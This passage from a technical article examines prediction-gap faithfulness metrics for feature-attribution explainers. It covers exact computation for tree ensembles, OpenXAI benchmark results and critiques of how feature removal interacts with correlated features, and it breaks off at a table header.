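This helps because the square of a sum splits into products of two terms. If c is the original prediction f(x), yᵤ is the number at leaf u, and P(u) is the probability that the noisy input reaches u, then:

PG²(x, S) = c² − 2c × [sum over leaves u of yᵤP(u)] + [sum over pairs of leaves u, v of yᵤyᵥP(u and v)]

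The 40 trees have 640 leaves in total, which makes 409,600 pairs, including each leaf paired with itself. A computer can handle that many.

The evaluator must still find the probability that the input reaches both leaves in a pair. The input reaches a leaf if each feature tested along the path falls within a certain range, so it reaches both leaves if each feature falls within the overlap of its ranges. For a feature with noise, the bell curve gives the probability of landing in the overlap. For a feature without noise, the probability is 1 if its current value lies in the overlap and 0 if it doesn't. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all the features tested on the two paths.

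Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a tree that has two splits. The first split tests whether income is below $50,000. If it isn't, the second tests whether the loan is below $35,000. The refused applicant earns $52,000 and wants $40,000, and the evaluator adds noise with a standard deviation of $5,000 to both amounts. The noise moves income below $50,000 with probability 0.345 and the loan below $35,000 with probability 0.159.

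| Leaf | Income | Loan size | Score | Probability | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below 50 | Any | 55 | 0.345 | 49 |
| B | 50 or more | Below 35 | 80 | 0.655 × 0.159 = 0.104 | 324 |
| C | 50 or more | 35 or more | 62 | 0.655 × 0.841 = 0.551 | 0 |

The applicant starts at leaf C with a score of 62. The squared gap is 0.345 × 49 + 0.104 × 324, or about 50.6. An input reaches only one leaf in a single tree, so pairs of different leaves have probability zero and drop out of the formula.

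Suppose the model adds a second tree that splits only on whether income is below $48,000. To reach leaf A in the first tree and the "48 or more" leaf in the second, income must be between $48,000 and $50,000, which has a probability of 0.133. Multiplying the probabilities of the two leaves would give 0.272, about twice the correct value, because both leaves depend on the same noisy income. So the method first combines the two leaves' conditions on each feature, then multiplies the resulting probabilities across features.

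For an ensemble with n nodes, counting both splits and leaves, the calculation takes O(n²) time, so doubling the size of the model roughly quadruples the running time. The algorithm moves down the trees one step at a time. Each step changes the range of only one feature, so only one factor in the product has to be updated. Computing every pair of leaves from scratch would take longer, because the evaluator would have to follow the whole path to each leaf. PGI² is the average of the squared gap over k = 1 to d, where d is the number of features, so it takes O(n²d) time.

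The algorithm applies to regression models, which predict a quantity such as a house price. A tree ensemble that predicts a probability usually passes the sum of its trees' outputs through a nonlinear function, after which the squared change no longer splits into a sum over pairs of leaves. An evaluator could still apply the algorithm to the sum of the outputs itself, but the result would measure changes in that sum, not in the probability.

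### Exact calculation or sampling?

Gajewski and colleagues compared their exact algorithm with sampling on three datasets (red wine quality, California house prices and voice recordings of people with Parkinson's disease). For each dataset they trained a single tree and an ensemble of up to 40 trees, with at most four questions on any path. They calculated the squared gap for 20,000 random pairs of an input and a feature set, at three noise widths, then measured how accurate sampling was when it ran for about as long as the exact algorithm.

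The study also tested quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces random draws with points that spread more evenly, without the clusters and gaps that random draws leave. It used the Halton sequence, which for one feature runs 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on, placing new points in the gaps. A second feature uses thirds and ninths in the same way. The evaluator converts each fraction to an amount of noise by treating it as a percentile of the bell curve.

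The table gives the average error as a share of the average exact value, with the range over the three noise widths.

| Dataset | One tree, Monte Carlo | One tree, quasi-Monte Carlo | 40 trees, Monte Carlo | 40 trees, quasi-Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine | 0.122–0.136 | 0.040–0.054 | 0.009–0.019 | 0.001–0.003 |
| California housing | 0.129–0.158 | 0.043–0.051 | 0.010–0.018 | 0.001–0.002 |
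| Parkinson's | 0.064–0.085 | 0.011–0.092 | 0.008–0.015 | 0.002–0.004 |

For single trees, the exact method is clearly better. There was time for only 100 to 500 draws, and ordinary Monte Carlo was off by 6% to 16%. For the ensembles, there was time for 4,000 to 20,000 draws, and its error fell to between 0.8% and 1.9%. Quasi-Monte Carlo reduced the ensemble error further, to 0.4% or less. It did worse than ordinary Monte Carlo in only one of the 18 settings, where it used 100 draws and ordinary Monte Carlo used 500.

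A rough count of steps shows why sampling compares better with the exact method as models grow. A full tree with four levels of questions has 31 nodes, so the exact method takes about 31², or 961, steps. One random draw takes four steps, so about 240 draws fit in the same time. With 40 such trees, the exact method takes about 1.5 million steps and a draw takes 160, so nearly 10,000 draws fit. The exact method's time rises with the square of the model's size, while the time for one draw rises at most in proportion to size. For ensembles with hundreds of trees, quasi-Monte Carlo is therefore probably more practical, unless the evaluator needs a very precise answer.

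The squared gap is easier to calculate exactly than the absolute gap but harder to estimate by sampling, because a few large changes in the prediction dominate the average. If these changes follow a normal distribution, the squared gap needs about 3.5 times as many draws as the absolute gap for the same relative precision. Under the same assumption, the error in the squared gap should average 1.8% with 4,000 draws. Gajewski and colleagues measured 1.8% and 1.9% in the two settings where ordinary sampling used that many draws.

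### The exact method needs independent noise

The calculation multiplies probabilities over features, which is valid only if the noise on each feature is independent of the noise on the others. In the example, the probability of reaching leaf B was 0.655 × 0.159 = 0.104. If the noise on income and the noise on loan size instead had a correlation of 0.6, as income and loan size do in the bank's records, income would usually fall when the loan fell below $35,000. It would often fall below $50,000, which would put the applicant at leaf A. With the same tree, applicant and amount of noise on each feature, the probability of reaching leaf B would drop to about 0.043, and the squared gap would drop from 50.6 to about 31.

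The method works with any distribution, not just a bell curve, as long as the evaluator can look up the probability that a new value falls below a given threshold. The distribution can differ between features. The method therefore covers marginal replacement if the evaluator draws each feature's new value separately. It doesn't cover copying income and loan size together from another applicant, because those values are related.

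Conditional replacement generally invalidates the product step as well, because the new values depend on each other and on the features that the evaluator keeps. The formula with pairs of leaves would still hold, since splitting the square does not require independence. But for each pair of leaves, the evaluator would need the probability that several related features all fall within their ranges, given this applicant's other values. That requires a model of how the features depend on one another, which adds computation and introduces its own errors, so the O(n²) result does not apply.

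## Which explanations score well, and do other metrics agree?

In the 2022 OpenXAI benchmark, gradients and LIME generally get high prediction-gap scores, and SHAP often gets low ones. Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of eight datasets, seven real and one artificial, then scored six explainers and a random control.

Four of the six explainers use gradients: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the applicant's input, and Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value. The other two explainers are LIME and SHAP.

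The table gives the scores for logistic regression on two of the datasets. The HELOC model predicts whether a homeowner will repay a credit line, and the Adult model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Explainer | HELOC PGI | HELOC PGU | Adult PGI | Adult PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
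| Integrated Gradients | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| LIME | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.126 | 0.063 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.046 | 0.096 | 0.062 | 0.124 |
| SHAP | 0.045 | 0.096 | 0.062 | 0.125 |
| Random | 0.039 | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.130 |

A PGI of 0.076 means noise on the top-ranked features moved the predicted probability by 7.6 percentage points, averaged over k. On HELOC, SHAP's ranking scored 4.5 points and a random ranking scored 3.9. On a scale where a random ranking is 0 and the gradient is 100, SHAP scores 16 on HELOC and 23 on Adult. PGU ranks the explanations in nearly the same order.

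### Why the gradient wins on logistic regression

This result follows from the formula for linear models, where ranking features by coefficient size gives the highest PGI. The same holds for logistic regression, because a larger change in the score still produces a larger change in the probability. On HELOC, where all the features are continuous, no explainer could beat the gradient except through chance variation in the noise.

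SHAP ranks features by coefficient times distance from a reference value, so it can put a heavily weighted feature near the bottom, as it does with the refused applicant's income. The evaluator then perturbs that feature late, which lowers SHAP's PGI but doesn't show that SHAP measured contributions relative to the reference badly.

Replacing values with averages, which better matches what SHAP measures, reverses the result. For the refused applicant, SHAP's ranking then moves the score by 11.6 points, averaged over k, compared with 7.3 for the gradient ranking.

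Some of the results in the table are also not independent. For logistic regression, the gradient at any point is the list of coefficients times a single number. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input or along a path changes only that number, so SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients must give the same ranking as the plain gradient.

Integrated Gradients placed where it did because Agarwal and colleagues turned off one of its usual steps, which multiplies the averaged gradient by the distance from the reference input. With that step on and a reference of zero, its ranking on logistic regression would match that of Gradient × Input, and its HELOC score would drop from 0.076 to 0.046.

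SHAP's score depends on the reference too. The benchmark's list of settings gives no reference for SHAP, but SHAP's scores on logistic regression are very close to those of Gradient × Input, which suggests a reference of zero. After OpenXAI's rescaling, zero is the lowest value of each feature in the data. In the loan example, this would mean comparing the applicant with someone who has the lowest income, the smallest loan and the smallest savings in the data. SHAP might score differently with the average applicant as its reference.

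On Adult, LIME slightly beats the gradient, although its ranking matches the coefficients less well. This is possible because Adult has yes-or-no features, which the noise either flips or leaves alone, so ranking by coefficient size is not certain to be best. Suppose a continuous feature and a yes-or-no feature both have a coefficient of 10, and the predicted probability is 50%. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the continuous feature moves the probability by about 0.18 on average. The yes-or-no feature flips 8% of the time, and each flip moves the probability by at most 0.5, so the average change is at most 0.04.

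### Neural networks and an exception

For the neural networks, no simple formula decides the winner in advance. The table gives PGI on the seven real datasets.

| Dataset | Gradient | LIME | Gradient × Input | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| COMPAS | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0.072 | 0.035 |
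| Framingham | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.079 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| HELOC | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| German Credit | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.065 | 0.063 | 0.030 |

The gradient and LIME lead on six of the seven datasets, and their scores never differ by more than 0.001. SHAP's position varies a lot. On Framingham its score closes most of the gap between random and the gradient, while on Adult it does no better than random.

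German Credit is the exception, with Gradient × Input and SHAP ahead. Their lead may be chance, since each of these averages has a standard error of 0.004. Another possible reason is that German Credit has many categorical features, which expand its 20 columns to 60. The noise flips these features completely, and the slope at the applicant's current values may not predict the effect of a complete flip well.

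Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were the most faithful explainers on average. The data support the narrower claim that these methods best predict which features will change the output under small independent noise.

The benchmark's published results also don't show how correlation between features affects the scores. By default, the features in its artificial dataset are independent within each cluster of data points. Users can add correlations, but the published results don't include such a test. The real datasets come with no correct explanations of the neural networks.

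### Scores from different models

The Adult neural network reacts more strongly to noise than the German Credit one, so every explainer has more room to score well on it. In the neural network table, even the random ranking scores 0.069 on Adult, which is higher than the gradient's 0.056 on German Credit. The gradient's 0.230 on Adult therefore doesn't show that it explains that model better. The benchmark's summary averages raw scores over datasets, which gives the most weight to the most sensitive models.

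*Normalized AOPC* raises this problem for AOPC, the average fall in the predicted probability as the evaluator removes features in order. Suppose two classifiers each give the same four-word review a 0.9 probability of being positive, and removing all four words lowers this to 0.1. Classifier A relies on one word, and removing it causes the entire fall of 0.8. Classifier B uses all four words, and removing them one at a time lowers the probability by 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.

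| Model and explanation | Fall after each removal | AOPC | Lowest and highest possible | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, key word ranked second | 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.200 to 0.800 | 0.67 |
| B, best possible ranking | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.575 | 0.425 to 0.575 | 1.00 |

The explanation of model A puts an irrelevant word first and still gets a higher AOPC than a perfect explanation of model B. Rescaling each score by the lowest and highest scores possible for that model corrects this. Without rescaling, a developer who compares two classifiers by AOPC may choose the one that depends on fewer words and believe it is easier to explain.

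The same argument applies to PGI. Reporting the random baseline next to each score helps, but a full correction also needs the best possible score, which is easy to find for a linear model and hard for a neural network.

### Does PGI favour explainers that resemble it?

Rawal and colleagues argue that metrics like PGI may only encode a preference for certain explainers. They start with metrics such as infidelity, which measure how well the attributions predict the model's output on altered copies of the input. By definition, the explainer with the lowest prediction error on those copies scores best.

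Several known explainers each win for a particular choice of copies. A version of LIME wins when the noise is normally distributed and errors are squared, and the gradient wins as that noise shrinks towards zero. SHAP wins when the copies instead swap some of the input's values for the averages, with suitable weights. A benchmark of this kind would therefore be weak evidence of which explainer is best, because the winner depends on which copies the evaluator chose.

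The argument holds exactly for infidelity. Rawal and colleagues extend it to PGI, which they describe as the same construction with absolute errors instead of squared ones. This extension needs more justification, because PGI contains no forecast and uses the attributions only to rank the features.

Suppose, for example, that a bank's score for a loan falls by the square of the difference, in years, between the loan's term and ten years, and rises by 0.5 points for every $1,000 of income. An applicant asks for a ten-year loan, and the evaluator adds noise with a standard deviation of one year to the term and $1,000 to the income. The term's gap is 1.0 points and income's gap is 0.40. But longer and shorter terms lower the score equally, so the best linear fit to the noisy copies has zero slope for the term. LIME and the gradient therefore both give the term no importance, even if LIME uses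 the same noise as the evaluator. They rank income first and get a lower PGI than an explanation that ranks the term first.

These explainers are therefore not guaranteed to score well on PGI, but they have a strong advantage whenever the model is close to linear across the width of the noise, because the linear formula then nearly holds with the gradient in place of the coefficients. OpenXAI also used the same noise width, 0.1, for LIME's samples, SmoothGrad's samples and PGI, so the close agreement between the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad is unsurprising.

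This preference is less clearly a fault. Someone who wants to know which small changes would move the output should prefer an explainer designed to find them. Any metric, including the one Rawal and colleagues propose instead, also has some ranking that maximizes it. The preference becomes a problem when an evaluator presents the winner as the most faithful explainer in general, without mentioning that the choice of noise determines what the metric measures.

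Rawal and colleagues also give a case where PGI gives the right and wrong explanations the same score. A model outputs 1 if the first feature is above zero and 0 otherwise, and ignores the second feature. If the first feature is 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would have to reach 20 standard deviations to change the output, so PGI is zero whichever feature the explanation ranks first. With a standard deviation of 1, the output changes in about 2.3% of draws, and PGI can distinguish the two explanations. A model that outputs a gradually changing probability would usually avoid this tie.

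### An explainer designed to win

An explainer that directly optimizes a metric should score well on it. Gajewski and colleagues built one from their squared prediction gap. It first picks the feature that gives the largest gap when perturbed alone, then repeatedly adds the feature that gives the largest gap together with those already picked, until all the features are ranked. With 11 features this takes 66 gap calculations, although there are almost 40 million possible orders. The procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best next step without looking ahead, so only its first choice is sure to be optimal.

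The study compared this greedy ranking with SHAP on the three datasets from the sampling experiment (wine quality, house prices and Parkinson's disease). The two often disagreed. For the 40-tree models, they chose the same top feature for 13% to 57% of inputs, depending on the dataset and the noise. The table shows the average PGI² for the 40-tree wine model, with noise measured in standard deviations of each feature.

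| Ranking | Scored with noise 0.1 | Scored with noise 0.3 | Scored with noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.013 | 0.051 | 0.221 |
| Greedy with noise 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.192 |
| Greedy with noise 0.3 | 0.022 | 0.078 | 0.266 |
| Greedy with noise 1.0 | 0.018 | 0.067 | 0.302 |

In every column, the greedy ranking made with the same noise as the test scores best. The ranking made with noise of 0.1 easily beats SHAP at that width but loses to it when the scoring noise is ten times wider. The same reversal occurs on the house-price data, while on the Parkinson's data the greedy ranking wins in every combination. This is good evidence for the core of Rawal and colleagues' argument, since matching the explainer's noise to the evaluator's clearly helps.

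Gajewski and colleagues then judged the same rankings by two other tests. In a retraining test, they removed the top one, two or three features from the data, trained a new model and measured its error. A larger error counts in a ranking's favour. SHAP did better in 26 of 27 comparisons. For the wine model, for example, removing SHAP's top two features raised the error to 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the top two from the greedy ranking with noise of 0.1.

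The remaining test kept the original model and replaced the top-ranked features with random draws from their own distributions. The greedy ranking did better in 19 of the 27 comparisons, but many of the differences were only a few per cent. Gajewski and colleagues saw a clear advantage only for house prices, with noise of 0.1 or 0.3. Oddly, the error in this test usually falls as more features are randomized. For SHAP on the wine data, it falls from 0.944 with one feature to 0.858 with three. One would expect losing more information to increase the error, so this test is weak evidence for either ranking.

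An explainer can therefore beat SHAP on prediction gap by up to about a factor of two without improving on other tests. Tuning an explainer to maximize PGI may not make it more faithful in any other sense.

### Verdicts from stability and similar cases

OpenXAI also measures stability, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. One of its stability metrics divides the largest change in the explanation by the change in the input. Agarwal and colleagues report it on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. For logistic regression, Integrated Gradients averaged 1.95, the gradient 3.16 and Gradient × Input 3.37. LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and the random control scored between roughly 10 and 15.

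LIME is among the best explainers on PGI but close to random on stability, while Gradient × Input does poorly on PGI and well on stability. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient rank the features of a logistic regression identically, yet their stability scores are far apart, probably because of sampling error. The stability test moves the input by only about 0.00001, so a tiny random difference between two SmoothGrad explanations becomes huge when divided by that distance. Stability also doesn't measure faithfulness, since an explainer that gave the same explanation for every input would be perfectly stable.

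AXE, the alternative metric from Rawal and colleagues, takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and finds the people in the data who are most similar to the person being explained on those features alone. It makes no altered copies. An explanation is good if the model's predictions for these similar people are enough to recover its prediction for the original person. In an example with one patient and a neural network that predicts diabetes, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. In OpenXAI's results on the same dataset, the gradient and LIME had a higher PGI than SHAP.

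One patient isn't enough to establish which explainer is better. AXE also measures how well features predict the output, which is different from whether the model uses them. If a model relies on income and ignores postcode, an explanation that names postcode could still score well on AXE when postcode predicts income.

Rawal and colleagues also ran OpenXAI's metrics on four of its datasets and report that the random explainer scored "particularly well" on PGI and PGU. This is hard to reconcile with the original benchmark, where the random ranking had the lowest PGI for 15 of the 16 models. The exception was the Adult network, where SHAP's PGI was 0.001 lower.

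### When two metrics prefer opposite explanations

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations in opposite orders. This is stricter than requiring different scores, since two metrics can use different scales and still rank explanations in the same order.

PGI and infidelity meet this condition on the bank's formula, in which the coefficients are 0.6 for income, −0.5 for loan size and 0.2 for savings. The table compares two explanations, using noise with a standard deviation of $1,000. Better explanations have higher PGI and lower infidelity.

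| Explanation | Income | Loan size | Savings | PGI | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | −5 | 2 | 0.58 | 52.65 |
| Second | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.02 |

The first explanation ranks the features correctly but makes every effect ten times too large. The second gets the size of each effect nearly right but swaps the top two features. The first scores better on PGI and the second scores better on infidelity, though both metrics are calculated correctly. PGI is more suitable for judging an explanation meant to rank features, and infidelity for one meant to predict what a change would do.

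Shanklin and colleagues argue that most disagreements between faithfulness metrics are of this kind. People can agree that an explanation should be accurate about the model and still disagree about what a list of attributions means. The designer of a metric has to settle that meaning by choosing which inputs to compare, which responses count in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. More noise samples won't resolve the disagreement, because each metric can be measuring its own target perfectly. The choice between metrics then has to be justified by how the explanation will be used.

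Their test case is the notice that a US creditor must send when it refuses an application, stating the principal reasons. They examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices. It uses a version of SHAP to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors, then names those with the largest shares.

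A refusal notice should show applicants where they fell short, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference profile close to the approval threshold over one far above it. Similarly, one of the example methods in the official guidance on the rule compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows a reference near the threshold, although its published illustration uses a more favourable profile.

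This use is less helpful when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The SHAP version splits the joint effect evenly, giving each interacting factor 2 points. Suppose the notice can name two reasons. The table compares three pairs by their total SHAP shares, the sum of the effects of correcting each factor alone, and the effect of correcting both at once.

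| Reasons named | Total SHAP share | Sum of separate corrections | Both corrected at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Short history and high credit use | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Short history and late payments | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Each criterion gives a different pair of reasons. Ranking factors by SHAP share gives late payments and inquiries, so the notice would not mention credit use. If the credit-use figure were a reporting error, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although correcting it alone would lower the risk score by 4 points. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one separately gives the two interacting factors, but correcting both lowers the score no more than correcting one. Ranking pairs by the effect of correcting both reasons at once gives a mixed pair.

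Separate corrections can also understate how much factors matter. If the bank applied the penalty whenever *either* of the interacting factors was bad, correcting one alone would leave the penalty in place, and neither would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues therefore ask whoever chooses a ranking for a notice to explain why it suits the notice's purpose, rather than offering a general rule for interactions.

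By this standard, PGI is a poor way to choose the reasons for a refusal. It adds small amounts of noise to the applicant's features in both directions, so the comparison is with slightly different versions of the same person rather than with someone the bank would approve. It also doesn't show whether a feature counted for or against the applicant. PGI is more useful to an engineer who wants to know which inputs the bank should record most carefully, because small errors in those inputs would change the score the most.

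## Why does removing a feature ignore its dependence on the others?

An evaluator who removes a feature from tabular data has to replace its value with another number, and that choice determines whether the altered input still resembles a real applicant.

Suppose the evaluator uses the bank's records of 100 applicants to test how much income matters for an applicant who has a high income and wants a large loan. *Marginal replacement* draws the new income from all 100 applicants. Half of them have low incomes, so half of the altered copies do too. *Conditional replacement* draws the new income only from the 50 applicants who want large loans. Since 40 of them have high incomes, only a fifth of the altered copies have a low income.

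In general, if S is the set of removed features and K the set of kept ones, the new values come from these distributions:

marginal replacement: p(S)

conditional replacement: p(S | K = the applicant's own values)

Marginal and conditional replacement are the same if the features in S are independent of those in K. Otherwise they can give very different prediction gaps. Suppose the model gives people who want large loans a 90% chance of repaying if their income is high and a 40% chance if it is low. For someone with a high income, the prediction drops by 50 points in every copy with a low income. The gap for income is then 25 points with marginal replacement and 10 points with conditional replacement.

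Covert and colleagues argue for conditional replacement. The model's average prediction for the 50 applicants with large loans is 80%, so 80% is its implied prediction for someone when only the large loan is known. Averaging over the conditional copies also gives 80%. Averaging over the marginal copies gives 65%, which would be correct only if income and loan size were unrelated. Covert and colleagues prove that conditional replacement is the only method whose average predictions obey the laws of probability for the real data.

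This leaves open which version a metric should use. Oh (2026) notes in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that conditional replacement keeps the features' dependence but changes the question. The 10-point gap measures the information income adds beyond loan size, while the 25-point gap is closer to measuring how strongly the model responds to income itself.

### Most removal methods ignore the kept features

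Conditional replacement is hard because the evaluator has to know how the features depend on each other. Most methods avoid this by choosing the new value independently of the kept features.

- **Zeros, averages and other fixed values.** Every applicant gets the same new value. Covert and colleagues show that using the average approximates conditional replacement only if the features are independent and the model is linear.
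- **Shuffled values.** The evaluator shuffles one column of the table, which gives each applicant someone else's value. For a single feature, this is marginal replacement.
- **Values from several people.** To replace income and savings, the evaluator can copy both from one other applicant or take each from a different one. Copying both from one person keeps the relation between income and savings, but neither method keeps their relation to loan size.
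- **Additive noise.** PGI and PGU use this method, with separate noise for each feature.

Additive noise differs from the other methods because it starts from the applicant's own value. Covert and colleagues require that, after a removal, two inputs with the same kept features get the same prediction. They point out that blurring an image doesn't meet this requirement, because a blurred region still depends on what was there. Neither does additive noise, for the same reason, so strictly speaking PGI does not remove features. But a value that has barely moved still roughly fits the applicant's other values, while a value taken from another applicant may not.

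### Extrapolation

Replacing values without regard to the rest of the input can create combinations that never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The model still returns a prediction for such inputs, but nothing in its training determined what that prediction should be.

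Hooker and Mentch tested a random forest, which averages many decision trees, in this situation. They generated 200 points with two features, x₁ and x₂, that lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. The outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ had no effect on it. The forest's predictions correctly depended almost entirely on x₁ where there were data, but they depended on both features elsewhere.

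This happens because a tree predicts the average outcome of the training points that fall in the same leaf as the input. No training points have a high x₁ and a low x₂, so a leaf that covers this empty corner must also cover points elsewhere. In some trees those points have high values of both features, and in others they have low values of both. Suppose the trees divide evenly between these two cases, and the evaluator starts from an input where both features are near 0. Raising either feature alone to 1 then moves the forest's prediction to 0.5, although the true outcome would be 1 after raising x₁ and 0 after raising x₂. The two features get the same prediction gap, even though only x₁ affects the outcome.

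Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small neural networks on data of the same kind and found that the networks' predictions differed from one another much more away from the data than near it. A prediction gap measured away from the data therefore depends partly on which network the evaluator has.

A linear model applies the same weights everywhere, and Hooker and Mentch prove that shuffling its features ranks them by their coefficients and spread, however correlated they are. Adding products of features can easily remove this protection. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a regression that included products of pairs of features to Boston house prices. On houses outside the training data, it was more accurate than a neural network and a random forest. It predicted $6,000 for a house priced at $8,800 in the data, but when SHAP replaced some of that house's feature values, one prediction was about minus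 $1 million. Extrapolation affected the random forest much less.

### How far removal moves two correlated features apart

A simple case shows how unrealistic the altered inputs become. Let a and b be normally distributed features with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best prediction of a from b is 0.9b, and in real data the average squared distance between a and this prediction is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

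With marginal replacement, the new value of a is independent of b. Its variance is 1 and the variance of 0.9b is 0.81, so the average squared distance between them is 1.81. This is about 9.5 times the normal amount, which is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Additive noise with standard deviation s adds s² to the normal amount, so the factor is (0.19 + s²)/0.19.

The last column of the table gives the share of altered inputs that lie farther from the prediction than 99.7% of real data.

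| New value of a | Average squared distance, compared with real data | Share farther out than 99.7% of real data |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional replacement | 1 | 0.3% |
| Noise, s = 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.3% |
| Noise, s = 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3% |
| Noise, s = 0.6 | 2.9 | 8% |
| Noise, s = 1.0 | 6.3 | 23% |
| The average, 0 | 4.3 | 15% |
| Marginal replacement | 9.5 | 33% |
| A fixed low value, −3 | 52 | 97% |

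Gajewski and colleagues used noise of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 standard deviations, so their experiments range from almost no extrapolation to a lot. OpenXAI also uses noise of 0.1, but applies it to features rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the data span six standard deviations, this noise is 0.6 standard deviations, and the factor is 2.9. The last row corresponds to setting a rescaled feature to zero, its lowest value in the data.

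Narrow noise therefore mostly avoids extrapolation, but it can miss a threshold further away, as it did with the bank's savings bonus. Hooker and Mentch point out the same problem with gradients and LIME.

Rawal and colleagues show the same trade-off in their example of a model that ignores its second feature. PGI began to give the right explanation a better score only at widths where the altered inputs were less likely to resemble the data. They add that an evaluator would need to know what a correct explanation looks like to choose the width well.

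### Redundancy

Even if the inputs are realistic, the remaining features may still carry the information that the evaluator meant to remove.

Suppose a is an applicant's annual income and b is the same person's monthly income, both rescaled so that b always equals a. One bank uses the model f = a and another uses f = (a + b)/2. Both models give every real applicant the same prediction, so no test on real data can distinguish them, but their prediction gaps differ. The table gives the gaps for noise with a standard deviation of 1.

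| What the evaluator changes | Gap for f = a | Gap for f = (a + b)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| b alone | 0 | 0.40 |
| a and b, with separate noise | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| a and b, with the same noise | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When the evaluator changes only a, the second model's gap is half the first's, because half of its prediction depends on monthly income, which hasn't changed. The gaps are equal only when a and b change together. PGI draws separate noise for each feature, so even with both incomes in the top-k set, the second model's gap is only 71% of the first's. Researchers disagree about whether two such models should get the same score.

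Narrower noise doesn't help, because halving the noise halves every number in the table and leaves the ratios the same. The same is true if a and b have a correlation of 0.9 instead of being copies. With s = 0.1, the altered inputs are then almost as realistic as the originals, but changing a alone still gives the second model half the gap of the first.

Conditional replacement doesn't help either. If b is a copy of a, the only income consistent with b is the applicant's actual income, so the gaps for a and b are zero in both models. This would suggest that neither model uses income.

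When the correlation is imperfect, the loss is smaller but still large. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated an importance measure based on the average squared change in the prediction when one feature gets a new value. For two features with equal weights, the conditional version fell from 0.167 to 0.033, about 20% of its original value, when the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9. The calculation with a and b gives almost the same result, since b can't predict 19% of the variance in a.

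Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to a whole group of correlated features, even if the group matters a great deal. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing pairs of features together, because the importance of a pair can't be worked out from the separate scores of its members. For a linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ and features of equal spread, the squared change from replacing both together is proportional to:

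w₁² + w₂² + 2 × correlation × w₁w₂

The separate scores include only the first two terms. For the model (a + b)/2, those two terms add up to 0.5, and the missing third term accounts for the other 0.5.

The loss can also be total without conditional replacement. Suppose a model approves anyone whose annual *or* monthly income passes a threshold. For an applicant who passes on both, changing either number alone has no effect. Oh calls a feature "redundant" only in cases like this, where the other features weaken its effect and can supply at least half of what is lost. The incomes in the averaging model are not redundant in this sense, because each has the same effect whatever the other one is.

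### When the score rises or falls

Extrapolation can move a gap in either direction. In the random forest, it lowered the gap for x₁ and raised it for x₂. Erratic predictions usually raise gaps, because the metric measures the size of a change, regardless of direction. For example, a feature may have no effect on the model's predictions for real people, while the model's output away from the data is off by 0.1, sometimes up and sometimes down. These errors don't cancel, so the feature gets a gap of 0.1.

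Redundancy lowers the gap when the model splits a weight between correlated features, as (a + b)/2 does, but raises it when the weights have opposite signs. For example, f = 3a − 2b also gives every real applicant the same prediction as f = a, but changing a alone produces a gap three times as large. A regression on nearly identical features can produce such weights because the data barely constrain how the total weight is divided between them.

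The same calculation shows the effect on PGU. If an explanation ranks a first, its top-k set contains all the information about income. At k = 1, the gap from changing b is zero for f = a, which is a perfect score. For f = (a + b)/2, the gap is 0.40, which counts against the explanation even though b contains no information that a lacks.

Redundancy can change the order of the explanations because it affects only the features that share information, whereas a fault that changed every gap by the same proportion would keep the order the same. We can see the effect of redundancy by adding an unrelated feature c, such as savings, with a weight of 0.6. The table gives PGI averaged over k, again with s = 1, for an explanation that ranks annual income first and one that ranks savings first.

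| Ranking | f = a + 0.6c | f = (a + b)/2 + 0.6c |
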